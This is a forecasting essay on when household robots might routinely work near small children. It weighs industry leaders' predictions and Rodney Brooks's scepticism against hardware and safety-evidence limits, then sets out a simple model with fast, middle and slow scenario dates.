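Adcock's forecasts have also become more specific. In 2025 he said that useful humanoid work in the home was "single-digit years away", according to OODA Loop's *Figure AI founder Brett Adcock says there will soon be as many*. That July he said general robotics would be solvable within 24 months, or by mid-2027, according to TIME's *The robot in your kitchen*. He had also hoped that robots could work in a home all day by themselves in 2026.

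In November 2026 Adcock hoped that a Figure robot could do several hours of chores in any home "in the next sub six months, perhaps even sooner", but he would not promise it. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026), which reports his comments, puts the target at roughly May 2027. Meeting it would take a large improvement. At a 56% success rate, a robot has about a 6% chance of finishing five tasks in a row. To have an even chance of finishing ten in a row, it would need a 93% success rate. Adcock also says that Figure will sell to consumers only after it has proved the robot safe and reliable, so his target is for what the robot can do, not for when families can have one.

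Tesla's dates have slipped by at least a year. In July 2024 Elon Musk, its chief executive, hoped to produce the Optimus humanoid in high volume for other companies in 2026. By October 2026 he expected the first outside deliveries around the end of 2027, starting with industrial jobs. Accounts of the December 3 shareholder meeting differ on when Optimus will reach homes. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026), Musk said it could happen in roughly a year. According to 凤凰网科技's *特斯拉2026年股东大会* (2026), industrial customers come first, around the end of 2027, and homes follow gradually as production grows. Hale (2026), in *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027*, also notes this conflict and adds that Tesla's own report gives only a dash for Optimus production capacity. A household delivery in late 2027 is therefore possible, but 2028 or later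 seems more likely.

Both men have a large financial stake in these dates. Investors last valued Figure at $39 billion, and Musk expects Optimus to eventually bring in about 80% of Tesla's revenue, although Tesla reports none from it today.

### Other forecasts

Sergey Levine, a Berkeley professor who co-founded Physical Intelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that his median estimate for when a robot could run a household by itself was about 2030, meaning he thought earlier and later dates equally likely. He also has a commercial interest, but he gave a range instead of a sales target. A robot could meet his description without ever working near children.

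In an interview for *A robot vacuum cleaner is much more energy efficient than a humanoid* (Ellis, 2026), Jake Dyson, chief engineer of the vacuum-cleaner company Dyson, agrees with Musk's forecast that humanoids will be in many homes within three years, or by mid-2029. His company sells the appliances a humanoid might replace, which makes his agreement a little more persuasive, but "in many homes" could include robots that a human operator controls.

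Brooks, the best-known sceptic, predicted in January 2018 when a robot would be able to get around almost any American home, with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps between furniture. He expected a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035. By mid-2026 he thought the two product dates were "in real danger" of being too early, because he had seen no such demonstration. He complained that the "homes" in company videos were film sets with wide, clear walkways and no people around. Soon afterwards, Figure published tests in rented homes that address part of that complaint, but they don't show a robot coping with a family.

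Brooks also made the only prediction here that directly concerns robots near people. He expects that at the end of 2035 it will still be too dangerous to stand near a humanoid that walks, unless engineers have found a different mechanical design by then. If he is right, no two-legged robot will ordinarily work around toddlers for at least nine years. The prediction doesn't apply to wheeled robots, and a soft, low-inertia humanoid might count as the different design he allows for.

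His record is good but easy to overrate. A "no earlier than" prediction comes true if nothing happens, and he scores his own predictions. He also founded Robust AI, which sells mobile robots for warehouses and factories, so he isn't a neutral judge of humanoids. Some of his twelve objections to humanoid makers' promises in January were too strong. For example, he said their robots had demonstrated no practical work, but Figure's had already spent months loading parts at BMW. His doubts about another chief executive's claim that humanoids will be in 10% of American households by 2030 are better founded. That would take about 13 million robots, which Tesla's new production line would take 13 years to build at its full planned rate.

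### Why it could happen quickly

AI has often progressed faster than forecast. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers when AI would have an even chance of matching people at various tasks. The median answer was about 34 years for matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students, but AI systems were scoring above the best students within ten. The same survey gave 5.6 years for folding laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop worker, which would have been 2022. That year, a fast research robot in Ken Goldberg's laboratory still needed nearly two minutes per garment. The laundry forecast was somewhat too optimistic, so AI's tendency to progress faster than forecast may not extend to robots.

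Progress since then has been much faster. Adding data on human behaviour greatly improved Figure's results in unfamiliar homes. Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes a partnership to collect much more of this data with Brookfield, which owns more than 100,000 homes. The cloud company Nscale is also due to supply Figure with up to 100,000 of Nvidia's next AI chips from the second half of 2027. Adcock says data and computing power are Figure's main constraints. If so, his May 2027 target is ambitious, because it falls before the chip deliveries begin.

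Fleets are also growing. Adcock says that Figure has well over a thousand robots at its own site and a factory that could build about 40,000 a year. Lambert reports that Tesla plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots to practise tasks in what it calls an Optimus Academy.

Prices are already falling. NEO costs $20,000, but *Forget the LG CLOiD* (Morgan, 2026) reported in July that Weave's Isaac 1 had gone on preorder at about $8,000. A month later, the startup Nori was selling a household robot, the A3, for $1,688. *Household robot promises to handle chores for under $1,700* (Ghoshal, 2026) reports that Nori would assemble only 100 in its second batch. Owners can customise the A3 and train it themselves. This is good for the price but worrying near children, because the owner may be the only person who has tested what the robot has learned.

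### Why it could take longer

Hardware is still a serious problem. Tesla's engineers told investors that the hand was among the most difficult parts of the Optimus robot and that its custom gears were not yet reliable enough. A finger has to be soft enough to hold delicate things and tough enough for constant use, and it can't heal as skin does. Musk also wants to be sure that Optimus won't wear out after a month. If he means a month of round-the-clock factory work, that is about 720 hours, or about a year of home use at two hours a day.

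The makers of these robots are often more cautious than their advertisements suggest. Brooks cites a Wall Street Journal article from December 2025 in which several company leaders tried to lower expectations. One of them, Kaan Dogrusoz of Weave, compared today's humanoids to the Newton, a handheld computer that Apple launched in the 1990s before the technology was ready. His own product doesn't walk, so he has a reason to criticise robots that do.

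In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks argues that a new research idea usually takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and that forecasters confuse the speed of research with the speed of deployment. Research on household chores may be well advanced, since robots now do some of them in strangers' homes. Research on stopping a balancing robot safely beside a child is much less advanced. The monitors that predict whether a humanoid can stop without falling date from 2026, and engineers have not tested them near toddlers.

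Better AI would also do less to speed up the rest of the process. It can improve a robot's control policy overnight, but hours of safe operation in family homes can only be accumulated in real time. Committees have to agree on tests, and parents have to get used to the robot. A serious injury to a child could delay all of this.

### A simple model

Ordinary work around small children needs five things: a reliable robot, evidence that it is safe, suitable rules, an affordable price and willing parents. It begins when the last of them is in place:

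$$T = \max(E,\, L,\, P,\, A)$$

Here $E$ is the date when the evidence is complete, and $L$, $P$ and $A$ are the dates for rules, price and acceptance. Reliability is part of $E$, because a company that is still making large changes to its robot can't build up a useful safety record:

$$E = R + s + \frac{H}{365\,n\,h}$$

$R$ is the date when the robot becomes reliable, and $s$ is the number of years needed for tests with child dummies and an outside review. The fraction is the length of a family trial in years. In it, $H$ is the required number of hours with a child within reach, $n$ is the number of families, and $h$ is the number of hours each family contributes per day.

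Forecasts based on one condition tend to be too early because the model requires all five. Suppose each condition has an 80% chance of being in place by 2032. If they are independent, the chance of having all five by then is only 33%. In practice some will arrive together, since good evidence helps with both rules and acceptance, so the true figure would be between 33% and 80%.

The scenarios below are for a wheeled robot that folds laundry, picks up toys and clears tables, but carries no hot drinks or knives. Each family contributes one hour a day. "Reliable" means the robot can do these chores for weeks in most homes without remote help, and "suitable rules" means a recognised safety test that includes children.

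| | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot is reliable | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2031 |
| Dummy tests and review | 6 months | 1 year | 1 year |
| Family trial | 1 million hours, 5,000 homes | 3 million hours, 3,000 homes | Stops after a year when a child is badly hurt, then 3 million hours in 3,000 homes under new rules |
| Evidence complete | Early 2029 | Autumn 2032 | Autumn 2040 |
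| Rules | 2028 | 2030 | End of 2037 |
| Price | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Acceptance | 2028 | 2031 | Autumn 2042 |
| **Ordinary work around small children** | **Early 2029** | **Autumn 2032** | **Autumn 2042** |
| Last condition | Evidence | Evidence | Acceptance |

The fast scenario assumes that Figure misses its May 2027 target by about seven months, or that another company reaches that target at the same time with a wheeled robot. It also assumes that thousands of families join a trial in mid-2028 and that nobody is seriously hurt. In the middle scenario, the engineers have another year, and three times as much evidence is needed from fewer homes. In the slow scenario, the accident happens at the end of 2033, regulators take four years to write mandatory rules, and many parents wait two years after the second trial before they trust the robot.

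Neither the fast nor the middle trial would prove that a robot meets the illustrative target of one serious injury per 10 million child-exposed hours. After 3 million hours without a serious injury, the upper bound on the injury rate is still one per million. The maker would have to make up the difference with a strong safety case based on soft surfaces, tested speed limits and chores that can't do much harm. If parents or regulators insisted on proof from operating hours alone, a trial of this size would take decades.

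The trials also put children at risk. If the robot's true rate were one serious injury per million hours, the middle trial would seriously injure about three children. The company should therefore begin with a few dozen homes and an adult within arm's reach of the child, and add families only while near misses stay rare. A gradual start would add months to both scenarios.

The middle scenario is the best guess for this kind of robot. The chance that it arrives by early 2029 is perhaps one in ten, because so much would have to go right in two years. The chance that it won't arrive by the end of 2042 is perhaps one in six. A two-legged humanoid would probably take several years longer than a wheeled robot in any scenario, because its maker would also have to show that it won't fall on a child. A robot that stays at a table and folds laundry could arrive sooner. Sunday's Memo is already close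 to reliable at that job, but the company has tried it in only 20 homes.

### What would change the estimate

The next useful test is whether Adcock meets his target. If outside observers see a robot work for several hours in occupied homes by mid-2027, with few interventions, the middle scenario's date for a reliable robot should move a year earlier. Its final date should also move a year earlier, to autumn 2031. Another edited video should hardly change either date.

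The size of the family trial matters almost as much. With 10,000 families instead of 3,000, the trial would reach 3 million hours in ten months, and the evidence in the middle scenario would be complete in autumn 2030. Acceptance would then come last, in 2031. If a company announced a trial of that size, with an independent ethics board and published near-miss counts, that would be a good reason to expect an earlier date.

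The date would come forward if a maker published child-dummy test results that gave the speed and point of contact for each blow. A manual that permitted the robot to work with a two-year-old in the room would be stronger evidence for an earlier date, particularly if an insurer had agreed to cover injuries. Cheaper robots would not bring the date forward, because price is not the last condition to be met in any of the scenarios.

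Signs of delay may be easier to spot. Makers might keep banning operation near children in their sales contracts year after year, remote operators might still be handling a steady share of chores in 2028, or robot hands might keep wearing out within months. A serious injury to a child in the next two years would be a stronger sign of delay than any of these, because no company yet has enough hours of safe operation near children to show that such injuries are rare.
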